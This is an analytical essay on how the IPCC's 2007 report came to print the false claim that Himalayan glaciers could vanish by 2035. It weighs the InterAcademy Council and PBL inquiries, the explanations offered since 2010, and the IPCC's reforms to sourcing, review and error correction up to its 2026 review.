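The Council's diagnosis is sound but limited, and its case study was rather cursory. It counted only two comments as relevant to the erroneous statement. It did not include Poh Poh Wong's request for retreat rates from outside Asia, which was directly relevant to the claim that Himalayan glaciers were receding fastest.

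The Council did include a comment from another file, in which India's government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft Summary for Policymakers and asked for it to be supported with a reference or deleted. The Council does not reproduce the conclusion, but it lists the objection among the comments on Himalayan glacier retreat. The writing team replied that it had removed the boxes in the draft and shortened and reworded the statements on each region. The date in the chapter stayed the same.

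### What the inquiries recommended on authors and reviewers

The IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors. The Council recommended that it adopt some, but did not specify them. For the 2007 report, some Co-chairs had used their own, including scientific excellence, geography, gender, age, viewpoint and the ability to work in a team. A team of scientists from across Asia could meet all of these without having any expertise in ice. Formal criteria would help with claims outside authors' fields only if they also required the Co-chairs to compare a team's fields with the subjects in its chapter's outline.

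Similarly, the Council's advice on regional chapters would not ensure that their authors included experts on each subject. In five of the seven regional chapters the Council counted, no more than one Contributing Author came from outside the region. It recommended that the IPCC keep seeking local experts but also engage outsiders who could make an essential contribution. Some scientists from developing countries had complained that their governments did not always nominate the best candidates, because officials did not know who they were or gave more weight to politics. The Council reported a suggestion that the IPCC also consult academies, learned societies and universities. These steps would widen the choice of authors, but an expert from outside Asia is not necessarily an expert on glaciers, and Asia had glaciologists whom the chapter had not used.

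The Council's suggestion that best fits the Himalayan case never became a formal recommendation. The Council observed that even the IPCC's long review process does not produce critical comments on every subject. It proposed targeted efforts to find qualified reviewers and noted that the best ones might be authors of other chapters or other Working Groups' reports. Georg Kaser and his colleagues on Working Group I's ice chapter matched that description. However, the Council wanted these efforts to concentrate on subjects that support key conclusions or appear in several chapters. The 2035 sentence supported no key conclusion, so it might still have escaped attention.

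PBL went further. It called the existing review "rather passive", since experts comment on whatever interests them and nobody ensures that a qualified person reads the rest. It wanted the Co-chairs to choose reviewers so that at least a few qualified people covered every part of every text. This would be a lot of work for a volume of nearly a thousand pages, but it deals better with out-of-field claims, because authors who lack a field's knowledge are poorly equipped to judge which of their sentences need a specialist's attention.

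Both inquiries also suggested finishing the regional chapters after the chapters on sectors such as water and health. The Council thought that Working Group I might publish a year or more before the other groups so that they could use its results. With that schedule, the Asia team would have had a finished chapter on snow and ice to consult.

PBL proposed paying for assistants to check each chapter team's references and numbers and to compare regional statements about climate with Working Group I's report. An assistant with no knowledge of glaciology could have found that the WWF report did not contain the chapter's area figures.

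### What they recommended on comments, sources and confidence

Nearly everyone the Council heard from wanted Review Editors to have a stronger role. The Council recommended that the IPCC encourage these editors to use their full authority, and give them better guidance and perhaps some staff. The editors would pay special attention to comments that point out contradictions, missing references or possible errors.

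The Council also wanted the Review Editors to summarise the most significant issues soon after each review closed. Authors would answer those in detail, give short answers to other substantive comments and ignore editorial ones. The US National Research Council, which produces hundreds of scientific assessments a year, had recently adopted a similar system. Such a system would stop a serious objection from getting lost among editorial comments, provided that the editor recognised it as serious. David Saltz's remark about the contradiction sat among corrections to grammar, and a hurried editor might have missed its importance.

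The Council was not quite consistent about grey literature. It judged the IPCC's rules adequate, but wrote in its conclusions that authors failed to follow them partly because the rules were vague. It recommended enforcing the rules, explaining how to evaluate such sources, flagging these sources properly in the report and stating which kinds are unacceptable. Many respondents to its questionnaire thought that newspaper articles and advocacy groups' reports were unacceptable. Banning them would have excluded the WWF report, but would have had less effect on text that an author had copied from a magazine without citing it.

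PBL wanted authors to use grey literature only where peer-reviewed journals had nothing on the subject. It also wanted to bar new material after the final review unless authors added it in response to a reviewer's substantive point. PBL aimed the second rule at cases like the Moroccan figure. The rule might well have allowed the WWF reference, because the Asia chapter's authors had added it after a reviewer asked for more references.

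The Council was most critical of how Working Group II had expressed confidence. Its authors had attached "high confidence" to claims with little evidence behind them, and to claims so vague that they could hardly turn out false. For instance, they had expressed very high confidence that some future impacts of climate change would negatively affect nearly all European regions. The Council recommended reserving probabilities for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. Authors would have to state what each probability was based on, such as measurements, model runs or expert judgement, and give a traceable account of how they had reached it. Unlike the vague claims, the glacier sentence was precise and easy to refute. But under these recommendations its author would have had to write down a reason for calling the likelihood "very high", and no good one was available.

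The Council also explained why the IPCC had been slow to respond in January. The IPCC's leaders told it that the senior communications post had been vacant and that contact had broken down with the 2007 report's Working Groups, which had disbanded. The full panel of governments met only once a year. The Council proposed an Executive Committee that could act between those meetings, for example by approving minor corrections to published reports. PBL suggested a public website where anyone could report an error.

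### Why review would still not be independent

Even with all these changes, the Council wrote, the review would not be truly independent. The Co-chairs of a Working Group are responsible for producing its report, and they also select the Review Editors who check whether its authors have answered their critics. For true independence, a person or body with no part in writing the report would have to choose the editors and hold them accountable.

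The InterAcademy Council again used the National Research Council as a model. There, a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversees reviews, with staff from outside the units that write the reports, and answers directly to the governing board. The InterAcademy Council suggested that the IPCC could appoint a small group of experts to do the same job under the new Executive Committee, or engage an international scientific body. But it was unsure which body had both the standing and the capacity for so large a task, and it left these as options. It formally recommended only encouraging Review Editors to use their existing powers.

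The Council arranged its own review differently. Its co-chairs, rather than the committee that wrote the report, appointed two monitors to make sure the committee considered the comments of twelve outside reviewers. Those comments remain confidential, so nobody can examine the committee's replies as the committee had examined the IPCC's replies.

The review's independence is open to question on other grounds. Pachauri was one of the two people who requested it, and the United Nations Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent organisations, paid for it under a contract worth $950,000. Several governments and the other parent, the World Meteorological Organization, also contributed. The findings do not suggest that the committee was trying to please them. It told the IPCC to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, criticised its leaders for straying into advocacy and recommended limiting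 its chair to one assessment because it considered two terms too long.

The committee's remit affected its findings more than the money did. It was asked to review procedures, so it looked for procedural failures and found them in the glacier case. It did not discuss which fields the Asia chapter's authors had worked in, or whether a more diligent team with the same training would have known the date was impossible.

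## Missing expertise or ignored procedure: the explanations since 2010

Georg Kaser had already answered the question the InterAcademy Council left aside. In January 2010 he told Hood that the 2035 date was "as wrong as can be wrong", and that the Asia chapter's authors had printed it because they knew no glaciology. Two days later the IPCC said the authors had misapplied its rules. Others have blamed the distance between the Working Groups, the use of unreviewed sources and the number of comments.

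Several of these explanations can be true at once, because some concern how the claim got into the draft and others why nobody removed it. They call for different remedies, though. The IPCC needed different authors or reviewers if the authors lacked knowledge, but only had to enforce its rules if the rules were sound and the authors ignored them.

### The explanations and their evidence

The best evidence for Kaser's view comes from Murari Lal, who admitted that none of the chapter's authors was a glaciologist and that they had therefore trusted the WWF report. The admission is more credible because Lal was defending his team when he made it. But the lack of a specialist only made the error possible, not likely. Every regional chapter covered subjects on which its team had no specialist. The same ten people wrote about cholera, coral reefs and rice, and no comparable error has been found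 in those sections, although they have had much less scrutiny.

Climate scientists who had not worked on the chapter put more weight on who had read it. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a blog post published the day before the retraction, said that too few people with relevant experience had seen the text, or that those who saw it had not commented publicly. Its writers were themselves an example, since they generally looked at Working Group I's volume and had not heard of the 2035 claim until December 2009.

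In February, *IPCC errors* (2010), by the same RealClimate bloggers, added two organisational causes. Reviewers chose what to read, so nobody had assigned a glacier specialist to the Asia chapter. The Working Groups also had to finish at nearly the same time, which made it hard for Working Group II to build on Working Group I's projections. The review file supports the first point, since no lead author of the chapter on snow and ice commented on the passage. The timetable explains less, because the opening chapter of Working Group II's volume had the same deadlines and still referred readers to the chapter on snow and ice.

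In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Graham Cogley and his colleagues blamed the errors on a disregard for scientific norms and wrote that respect for peer review and "concentration upon peer-reviewed work" could have prevented them. The glacier claim's provenance is strong evidence for this, but the IPCC also relied on a different WWF report for a sound claim in the same volume, that up to 40 per cent of the Amazon forest could react drastically to a slight fall in rainfall. When the Sunday Times attacked that claim, Daniel Nepstad, whose research lay behind it, replied that it was correct. RealClimate adds that the IPCC should have cited his peer-reviewed papers.

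David Victor, of the University of California, San Diego, told MIT Technology Review that banning grey literature would be a bad idea. He said a ban would exclude, among other material, measurements of the extent of glaciers.

Cogley did not think peer review was the whole answer either. Domain-b's *IPCC’s 2035 Himalayan glacial melt prediction by ‘not correct’* also quotes him on "a failure to review this data adequately by qualified experts". He suggested to MIT Technology Review that the IPCC make every cited source readily available to reviewers and that researchers on different parts of the report work together more closely. Better access to sources would have achieved little in this case, because the chapter's authors added the WWF citation after the last review and outside reviewers had no cited source to check.

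The IPCC's own explanation was that the authors had applied sound rules badly. It had good evidence for this, because they had not assessed the WWF report critically or dealt properly with the comments. But this explanation is almost impossible to refute. The rules require authors to check the quality and validity of each source, so whenever a false claim enters from a poor source, somebody must have broken them, whatever the underlying reason. The explanation was also convenient for the IPCC, because it implied that neither the rules nor the choice of authors had to change.

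Banerjee and Collins argued in Yale Climate Connections that the chapter went wrong mainly because its writers had not read their sources "carefully (or at all)". They wanted professional copy-editors to check facts, especially where reviewers had raised questions.

The InterAcademy Council pointed to tight schedules and weak Review Editors, but its own figures are another reason to doubt that overload was the main problem. The Asia chapter drew fewer comments than any other regional chapter except the one on small islands. It received 1,553, compared with 2,108 for the Australia and New Zealand chapter. A shortage of informed comments may have been a bigger problem for its authors than the total number of comments.

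Edwards, writing in 2022, agreed from his own experience that authors under time pressure might neglect some comments. He also described a more basic limit, which is that peer reviewers, unlike financial auditors, rarely test any part of the work they review. They rely on what they already know and on the authors' good faith, so no one is specifically responsible for checking whether a citation supports a sentence.

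He also observed that some reviewers of the IPCC's sixth assessment had no scientific affiliation and had published nothing but blog posts, yet occasionally caught significant errors. He added that chapter teams may give more weight to comments from senior scientists, because reviewers sign their comments. In the glacier case, an objection from Kaser might have been given more weight than David Saltz's, even though Saltz's needed only logic to support it.

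Târziu connects some of the controversies about the IPCC with its style of assessment. The IPCC surveys research without doing any, so it depends heavily on choosing its sources well. But this was equally true of the passages it got right, so it can't alone explain the glacier error. Two of the five reviewers of Târziu's article did not approve it.

A month before the retraction, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described how a weak claim gains standing once the IPCC has printed it, because later writers cite the IPCC as a peer-reviewed source. Pielke (2009), in *Peer Review in the IPCC*, called this the "laundering of grey literature" and quoted an October 2009 CNN report that gave 2035 as the IPCC's finding. Pielke was already a critic of the IPCC's work on disasters, but his point is fair. It explains the claim's later acceptance better than its inclusion in the chapter.

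Pielke also pointed out that IPCC authors in effect peer-review any grey literature they use. The procedural explanation therefore depends on expertise too, because a journal would not ask ten people to referee a report on glaciers if none of them was a glaciologist.

### Who could have caught each flaw

Another way to weigh the explanations is by how much a person had to know to catch each flaw in the passage. Banerjee and Collins listed three errors that readers could spot without opening any source. The table below lists nine such errors, one of which takes some familiarity with the IPCC's terms to spot.

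| Flaw in the printed passage | Who could have caught it | Who raised it before publication |
|---|---|---|
| The glaciers disappear by 2035, yet a fifth of their area remains | Any careful reader | Saltz |
| Total loss has a higher likelihood than partial loss | Any careful reader | Nobody; the authors created the flaw after the last review |
| "Its" refers to nothing in the text | Any careful reader | Saltz |
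| The table cited for a worldwide comparison covers only the Himalayas | Any careful reader | Wong |
| Himalayan glaciers cover both 30,000 and 500,000 km² | Any careful reader | No expert reviewer |
| A retreat of 2,840 metres in 121 years becomes 135 metres a year | Any careful reader | No expert reviewer |
| At its stated rate, the Gangotri would lose 2 per cent of its length by 2035 | Any careful reader | No expert reviewer |
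| The Ganges basin has only 10 per cent of the region's people | Any careful reader | Fang, who asked which region |
| A "very high" likelihood is not an official term | A reader who knows the IPCC's scales | Japan, which questioned the probability |
| The WWF report does not contain the area figures | Someone who opened the source | Nobody; the citation came after the last review |
| The WWF report had no formal review and cites a magazine | Someone who opened the source | Nobody, for the same reason |
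| The area figures describe all glaciers outside the polar regions, in 2350 | Someone who knew or found Kotlyakov's text | No expert reviewer |
| Some Karakoram glaciers were growing | Someone who knew research on the region | Fowler |
| Himalayan glaciers were not retreating faster than all others | A glaciologist | No expert reviewer, though Wong's request could have exposed it |
| The date requires ice loss 25 times as fast as before | A glaciologist | Kaser, by his own account, after the reviews had closed |

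Only four of the 15 flaws required knowledge of glaciers or of glacier research to spot. The count depends on how one divides the flaws, but under no reasonable division would most of them require a specialist. Saltz had recognised that a set of statements was inconsistent. In his account of trespassing, Ballantyne remarks in a footnote on Socrates that someone can do this without trespassing on anybody's field.

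This favours the procedural explanation, but less than one might conclude from the numbers, because the authors could have corrected nearly every visible flaw and kept the date. They could have answered Saltz by deleting the sentence about area, dropped the table, corrected the population figure and changed the "very high" likelihood to "very likely". The passage would have been shorter and clearer, and good copy-editing might have made it more persuasive, but it would have been just as false.

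Only one of the flaws that any reader could see, the Gangotri's slow retreat, was direct evidence against the 2035 date. A confident author could have explained it away, since glaciers also thin as they retreat. Checking the WWF report would not have exposed the error either, because the report does contain the date.

A careful reader could therefore see the passage was unreliable, but needed knowledge of glaciers to see that the date was impossible. Kaser told Hood that it was "not even worth discussing". Procedure could have removed the date only if the authors had treated the visible faults as a reason to cut the claim or ask somebody who knew the subject.

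The writing team deleted a version of the same claim from the draft Summary for Policymakers after India's government objected to it, without any argument about ice. The sentence, which The Hindu reprints, said that at current rates of warming the glaciers could shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the 2030s. By contrast, the chapter's authors responded to Clair Hanson's complaint about missing references by adding the WWF report.

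The comparison is imperfect, because the team's reply to India mentioned only shortening and rewording. Still, India had asked for either a reference or deletion, and governments were about to go through that summary line by line. Hanson had only pointed out that references were missing, and the authors could satisfy her by adding one. The Hindu also notes that neither India's government nor any Indian expert had objected to the chapter's more drastic statement. It infers that the officials had read only the roughly 20-page summary.

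Not every specialist would have caught the error. Syed Hasnain was a glaciologist, and Fred Pearce says that Hasnain confirmed the 2035 date to him. Three people with relevant training contributed to the WWF report. Most glaciologists would have rejected the date immediately, but the chapter's authors would have had to ask one of them.

### Whether the authors trespassed

Trespassers, in Ballantyne's sense, pass judgment on questions outside their competence. The Asia chapter's authors may not have passed judgment at all, since they took the claim from another source.

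There is a good case that the ten scientists responsible for the glacier claim, who worked in other fields, overstepped their expertise. The IPCC asked its authors to assess what they read, not just pass it on. They gave the date as the IPCC's own statement rather than one scientist's estimate, and they told readers that its likelihood was very high. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, describes experts who carry their privileged status into domains outside their specialisation and "presume to speak authoritatively" there. The scientists' confident statement about glaciers in a United Nations panel's report fits that description closely.

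The defences that Ballantyne considers would not have helped the authors. Glaciology had relevant evidence, and nothing in their own fields could settle the date. Ballantyne points out that a person whose skills transfer to another field may still lack that field's evidence, so it would not have helped Lal, a climatologist, to argue that his skills carried over to glaciers.

The opposing argument is that the IPCC authors were too trusting but did not trespass. Levy and Varley define a trespasser as someone who expresses an opinion based on "their own assessment of the evidence", and the IPCC authors appear to have made no assessment of their own. Ballantyne also accepts that laypeople can responsibly believe an answer because an expert has vouched for it, and Hasnain had chaired an international working group on Himalayan glaciers.

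The IPCC authors had only other people's accounts of Hasnain's testimony. If they copied the passage from Down To Earth and then lost the source, they did not know whose word they were taking. They therefore failed Levy and Varley's test of knowing how and to whom to defer.

Authors who carefully defer to an expert can still get a claim wrong, because that expert may not represent the field's evidence. Ballantyne acknowledges in a footnote that he has not explained how outsiders can tell whether an expert does. Hasnain might have confirmed the date to an author who telephoned him in 2005, while Kaser would have told the same author that it was absurd.

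The authors could also argue that they had not chosen to write outside their fields. Governments had approved an outline for a chapter on Asia, and the Working Group's Bureau had picked the team. This reduces their blame, but they still lacked the necessary knowledge. Ballantyne's rule is about how confident people should be, and it applies no matter who gave them the question. The team could have made its statements about the rivers conditional on Working Group I's findings.

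The plea shifts some responsibility to the people who put the team together. Ballantyne writes mainly about individuals, but he thinks the problem "points toward social solutions", such as having researchers in neighbouring fields spend more time with each other. One of his examples is Harvard's Department of Social Relations, where anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists worked together from 1946 until the early 1970s. The IPCC had experts in the necessary fields, but they worked on separate volumes.

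On balance, trespassing describes the printed sentence better than it describes how the authors came to print it. The sentence gave readers a confident claim from people who could not judge it. But the trespassers in Ballantyne's examples usually have too much faith in their own opinions. This team seems hardly to have considered the claim, so it is more accurate to say they were careless about whom they trusted.

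### How often citations fail

Citations in research often do not support the sentences they are attached to. The best measurements of this come from medicine, where researchers since the 1980s have compared samples of claims with the works cited for them. They call a cited claim a "quotation", even when it does not use the source's words.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 of these studies, which were published between 1985 and 2024 and covered 32,074 quotations from 14 countries. They found errors in 16.9 per cent of quotations (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). In 8.0 per cent the error was major, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all. In one early study, the major errors included a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited works that did not mention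 the condition. A minor error was a reference to 42 patients where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Error rates had not improved over the four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), had reported a higher total error rate of 25.4 per cent, but most of the difference comes from a change of method. Authors often cite one reference several times, so dividing errors by the number of references overstates the rate. For 22 studies that did not report the number of quotations, the researchers now estimated it from an average of 1.56 quotations per reference. Applying this correction to the 28 older studies lowered the earlier estimate to 17.0 per cent.

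Error rates also vary widely around the average. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate from 5 to 46 per cent. Raters must use some discretion in judging whether a source supports a claim, but they agreed fairly well in the studies that measured agreement.

By these standards, the IPCC made a major error in citing the WWF report for the area figures, because the report does not contain them. It does contain the disappearance date, so a checker who compared the date in the two texts would have found at most a secondary quotation, meaning a claim cited from a work that took it from somewhere else. Many researchers count secondary quotations as errors. In the studies that reported them, secondary quotations made up 5.3 per cent of all quotations. Baethge and Jergas recognise that a quotation can match its source perfectly and still be false because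 the source is wrong.

The medical studies show that peer-reviewed authors, working in their own fields, regularly cite sources that do not support their claims. The studies do not give an error rate for the IPCC, because they dealt mostly with original research articles and rarely with reviews or grey literature, and because IPCC drafts go through far more readers than a journal article does. As an illustration of scale only, the 2007 report cited some 18,000 references, and if 8 per cent of them failed to support the text, it would contain more than 1,400 such errors.

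In *Academic urban legends* (2014), Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced a popular but false story back through its citations. In the story, scientists in the 1890s misplaced a decimal point, which made spinach appear to have ten times its real iron content. Writers had long used the story as a warning against careless science. Rekdal began with an article by Larsson and tracked down its source, a work by Hamblin. According to the Chartered College of Teaching, Hamblin's version differed from Larsson's. Hamblin wrote that the mistake dated from the 1890s but that other scientists exposed it only in the 1930s, and he gave no reference for this.

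Another researcher, Sutton, had argued in 2010 that the inflated iron figures had other causes, such as contamination or a confusion between fresh and dried spinach. The decimal-point story, meant as a correction, had therefore become a legend itself, spread by people who thought they were fighting bad scholarship. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, described the story as just as full of mistakes as the tale it was meant to correct, and the blogger admitted to having believed it.

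Similarly, Banerjee and Collins could not find a single account of the glacier affair that covered all the relevant issues without at least one substantial error. In RealClimate's February post, for example, climate scientists explaining the mistake to the public wrote that the chapter had called an 80 per cent loss of area "very likely". The chapter had called that loss "likely" and expressed greater confidence that the glaciers would disappear completely.

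A case from ecology is closer still, because it also involves a number from an unreviewed source. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of the share of the Earth covered by lichens to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. Other works had cited those articles 4,125 times in total. Some writers had changed the number or its context, and some had repeated it without naming a source.

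This is a problem for the advice to concentrate on peer-reviewed work. An author who took the lichen figure from one of those articles could cite a reviewed journal and still repeat an estimate without evidence, because peer review of the article had not supplied the evidence missing from the original. To discover this, the author would have had to follow the citations back to 1987.

### What expertise can and cannot catch

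In the Dutch sea-level case, by contrast, the people who supplied the figure had the right expertise, but they still described the area at risk of flooding as the area below sea level. RealClimate doubted that this should count as an error, since the Dutch transport ministry used a figure of 60 per cent, for land below high water during storms, while others used 30 per cent, for land below mean sea level. PBL, however, treated its own sentence as an error and corrected it.

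Experts are good at noticing numbers far outside the possible range. Kaser could reject 2035 at once because it implied a rate of melting that no glaciologist would expect. Fifty-five per cent was familiar to Dutch specialists and close to other figures in circulation, so their knowledge gave them no reason to question it. To catch the error, somebody had to compare the wording with the definition behind the number. The same kind of comparison exposed the anchovy error.

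One case cannot show how often either kind of failure occurs. People noticed the glacier date because it was dramatic, wrong by a wide margin and embarrassing to a famous institution. A modest error in a dull paragraph would not have drawn the same attention. In February 2010 RealClimate's writers knew of one, or at most two, legitimate errors in the 2007 report, although critics had been searching the volumes for more. By July PBL had checked only part of one volume and found others, including a significant one in the Africa chapter.

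Nobody knows how often IPCC authors wrote outside their fields and got things right, whether by luck, by deferring to the right experts or by checking carefully. Without that number, researchers cannot say how much a missing specialist raises the risk of error. To find out, they would have to take a random sample of sentences from the chapters and record whether each team included someone competent in the subject, whether the cited source supported the sentence, and whether the sentence was true.

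## What the IPCC changed, 2011 to 2026

The IPCC rewrote its procedures in response to the two inquiries. At four meetings between May 2011 and October 2013, governments adopted a protocol for correcting errors, revised the rules on sources, authors and reviewers, agreed a conflict-of-interest policy, and created the Executive Committee that the InterAcademy Council had proposed. They have changed little in the rules for writing and reviewing reports since then, according to a chronology that the IPCC (2026) prepared for its meeting in Bangkok. The seventh assessment, now under way, therefore follows much the same rules.

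The IPCC attributed the glacier error to authors applying sound rules badly, and its revisions fit that account. They cover sources and corrections at length, but only briefly address whether a chapter's authors know the subjects they write about.

### Which sources authors may use

In the annex on literature, the IPCC tells authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work where it is available. It says that, in general, "newspapers and magazines are not valid sources of scientific information", and it rules out blogs, social networking sites, broadcasts and scientists' personal communications of results. Authors may still use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and "international and other organizations".

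These exclusions would have ruled out both *Down To Earth* and *New Scientist*, but the Asia chapter cited neither. It cited WWF, which clearly falls under "other organizations". The IPCC did not exclude advocacy groups' reports, although some people had wanted it to.

The annex is looser than the 1999 rules in three respects. The Council had asked for sources that had not been peer-reviewed to be properly labelled, but the IPCC dropped the label. The annex states only that "all sources will be integrated into the reference section".

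Authors also used to have to give the Co-chairs a copy of unpublished material. They now have to do so only if the source is not publicly or commercially available. This is sensible when most reports are online, but it means that authors don't have to give anyone else a copy of a public report like WWF's. Review Editors once had to ensure that authors used such sources consistently. They now "support and provide guidance", while the Coordinating Lead Authors, whose own team chose the sources, have to ensure consistency.

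The main requirement is still that teams judge the quality of each source, including journal articles. A team without a glaciologist would find this as hard today as in 2006.

The IPCC did not adopt PBL's proposal to bar new material after the final review. A team can still add a reference after outside review ends, which is how the WWF report entered the Asia chapter.

### Who writes and who checks

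The Council had recommended formal criteria for choosing authors, and the procedures now contain four. A team should aim to reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise, represent the world's regions, include both newcomers and experienced IPCC authors, and have a balance of men and women. The Working Group's Bureau must report to governments on how far it met these aims. For regional chapters, the IPCC should make every effort to recruit experts from the region, but also engage experts from elsewhere who can make "an essential contribution".

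None of this requires anyone to compare a team's fields with the subjects in its outline. One small provision comes close, saying that when the Secretariat tells governments who the authors are, it should also indicate the general subject each person will contribute. A government that read such a list for the Asia chapter could have noticed that nobody was assigned to glaciers, but only if it was looking for the gap.

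The review procedures would have helped more if people had followed them. Co-chairs should seek "complete coverage of all content" in each round. Where part of one Working Group's report overlaps with another's, the other group's authors and Co-chairs should cross-check it. That rule would have sent the glacier passage to Kaser, Cogley and their colleagues in Working Group I.

But somebody first has to recognise that a passage overlaps, and Working Group II's Co-chairs did not do so with the glacier section. The procedures also do not require a record of which passages a qualified person has read, so if a paragraph draws no comments, its authors cannot tell whether specialists approved of it or never saw it.

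Each chapter now has two to four Review Editors, whereas before it normally had two. Their duties are nearly the same as before. They mainly ensure that substantive comments receive "appropriate consideration", and the Lead Authors still decide the final text.

The IPCC left the choice of these editors with the Working Group's Bureau, which also picks the authors. It did not take up the Council's option of having outsiders choose the editors. One editor should normally be a member of that Bureau, and the other an independent expert.

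The IPCC also did not adopt a more modest proposal, that Review Editors summarise the most important comments after each round so that authors answer those in detail. A comment like David Saltz's about the vanishing glaciers could therefore still be overlooked among comments on punctuation.

### The error protocol

In January 2010 the IPCC had no agreed way of correcting a published report. It adopted one, the error protocol, in May 2011. Anyone may report an alleged error to the Secretariat. The protocol covers everything from misprints to "complicated issues of sourcing, interpretation, analysis, or assessment", if the authors could have avoided the mistake with the information available when they wrote. Nobody may use it to add later research or reopen a difference of opinion with the authors.

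The table shows the route for an error in a chapter or a Technical Summary.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The Secretariat logs the claim and forwards it | Nobody yet | None |
| Screening | The claim goes forward unless all agree that it needs no action | The Working Group's current Co-chairs and Bureau | None |
| Authors accept the error | They draft an erratum, with at least two outside experts if they need help | The Bureau approves the wording | Two months if outside experts join |
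| Authors deny the error | Two Bureau members and at least one other expert, if possible a current author, examine the text | This group, then the Bureau | Two months to appoint the group, two for its answer |
| Disagreement continues | At least three experts with no part in the chapter, and no senior role in that assessment or the current one, take over | The IPCC's Chair appoints them | Two months to appoint them, normally two for their answer |
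| Still no agreement | The IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" describing the dispute | The Chair signs it | None |

The Working Group's support unit can correct misprints as soon as the authors agree. Errors in a Summary for Policymakers take longer to correct because governments, which approved its wording, must also approve the correction, though they may delegate this to the Executive Committee. Corrections are made first in the chapter and then in the summaries.

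The 2035 date would have qualified, because it was a false statement of fact and Kotlyakov's text had been in print since 1996. But the correction might have been slow. Murari Lal denied in December 2009 that the chapter was wrong, so the claim would have taken the route for authors who deny an error. The time limits on that route add up to eight months before anyone agrees on an erratum, and screening and approval have no time limits. In 2010 the IPCC conceded the error 46 days after the BBC's report. The protocol does not stop the IPCC's leaders from making a statement sooner, but it gives them a reason to wait.

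When authors accept that a chapter contains an error, they and the Co-chairs must decide whether correcting it "requires expertise beyond the author team". If it does, outside experts join them. The procedures don't require a team to make the same decision while it is drafting. If somebody had asked the Asia team in 2005 whether it could judge a forecast of glacier loss, its members would have had to say no or claim a competence that Lal later said they lacked.

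The only official review of how the protocol has worked is a brief one by the IPCC itself, *Procedural Matters* (2013). In it, the IPCC Chair reported 26 applications in a little over two years and judged that the protocol "is working very well". But the deadlines had proved very difficult to meet, because the right people were hard to reach and few agreed to join review groups. The Executive Committee proposed a uniform two months for each step, and governments adopted the change that October.

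The IPCC did not say who had made the 26 claims or how many had succeeded. Nearly one claim a month is a low rate for reports with tens of thousands of references. It could mean the reports contain few errors, or that few people check them.

The Committee also decided how to publish corrections. The official electronic version of a report stays unchanged, with corrections in a separate file, and a second "working version" has flags beside the faulty text. This preserves the record, but a reader who opens only the official version will find the mistake unmarked.

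### Whether the changes worked

The IPCC improved its treatment of Himalayan glaciers after the error. Its next assessment included a case study of them in Working Group II's 2014 chapter on fresh water, and Cogley was one of that chapter's Lead Authors. The projections for 2035 ranged from a 2 per cent gain in ice to a 29 per cent loss. For 2100, the average projected losses were 45 or 68 per cent, depending on emissions. The IPCC also acknowledged in the case study that the 2007 date had been wrong. It went further in 2019 with a special report on the oceans and the cryosphere. The glaciologist Regine Hock was one of two Coordinating Lead Authors of that report's chapter on high mountains.

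This shows that a volume on impacts can handle ice well if it recruits an expert on it. It is only weak evidence of whether the rules work, because no subject in the 2014 report was more likely to get special care. A paragraph that nobody had reason to worry about would be a better test.

In 2014 Bob Ward, of the London School of Economics, complained of errors in the same volume's chapter on economic sectors. Richard Tol, an economist who had spent years estimating the costs of climate change, was one of the chapter's two Coordinating Lead Authors. The chapter drew on a survey that Tol had published in a journal in 2009, in which two estimates were missing their minus signs, so losses appeared as gains.

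Tol published a correction and blamed "gremlins" for the errors. His original curve had shown net benefits from moderate warming, and the corrected one showed losses throughout. Before issuing the final volume that October, the IPCC removed a sentence suggesting that moderate warming might be beneficial.

Neither of the usual remedies for the glacier error would have prevented this one, because the author was an expert writing in his own field and the source was a peer-reviewed article. Catching the error, as with the Dutch sea-level figure, required someone to compare the numbers with the studies they came from. The IPCC changed the text within months, which suggests that it had become quicker to act on a complaint.

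The authors and Review Editors who are supposed to catch such errors have more comments to read than in 2007. Working Group II's 2022 volume drew 62,418 comments, by the IPCC's count, and had 231 Coordinating Lead Authors and Lead Authors and 39 Review Editors. That is about 270 comments per author, compared with 230 in 2007. The number per Review Editor grew much faster, from roughly 870 to 1,600. Review Editors are still volunteers, and their workload makes the uneven diligence that Edwards described less surprising.

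The rules are clearer, there is a procedure for correcting errors, and one notorious subject has been treated properly. Nobody knows whether out-of-field claims have become rarer. To find out, somebody would have to audit the later volumes as PBL audited the 2007 report, using the same definitions of error so that the results could be compared. They would also have to sample the chapters directly instead of starting from the summaries as PBL did. Counting published errata wouldn't be enough, since an erratum exists only if somebody notices a mistake and reports it.

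### The review of 2026

The IPCC's principles require a review at least every five years. The review due in 2020 began but lapsed during the pandemic because governments wanted to hold it in person. In early 2026 the Executive Committee and the Bureau therefore drew up a list of twelve topics for the Bangkok meeting that March. The IPCC published the list and the comments behind it, which are the best recent account of where insiders think the procedures fall short.

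Several comments concern Review Editors. Şiir Kılkış, a member of the Bureau, said some chapters had more of them than others, and the seventh assessment had more chapters than Bureau members could cover. She also raised cases where a Review Editor comes from the same country or institution as the chapter's leading authors. She wanted Review Editors to identify reviewers so that each chapter's reviewers covered all the relevant expertise, especially where confidence was low. They are already supposed to help find reviewers under the IPCC's procedures, so her request suggests this duty has had limited effect.

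The IPCC's leaders also disagreed about who selects authors. The procedures give the job to each Working Group's Bureau, but the full Bureau's terms of reference can be read as giving it a share. Jim Skea, the IPCC's Chair, spoke of "genuine confusion" in the current cycle. Cromwell Lukorito, another Bureau member, acknowledged a tension between choosing authors for their region and for their expertise. The Asia team of 2007 is an example of that tension. Lukorito proposed more detailed criteria to resolve it.

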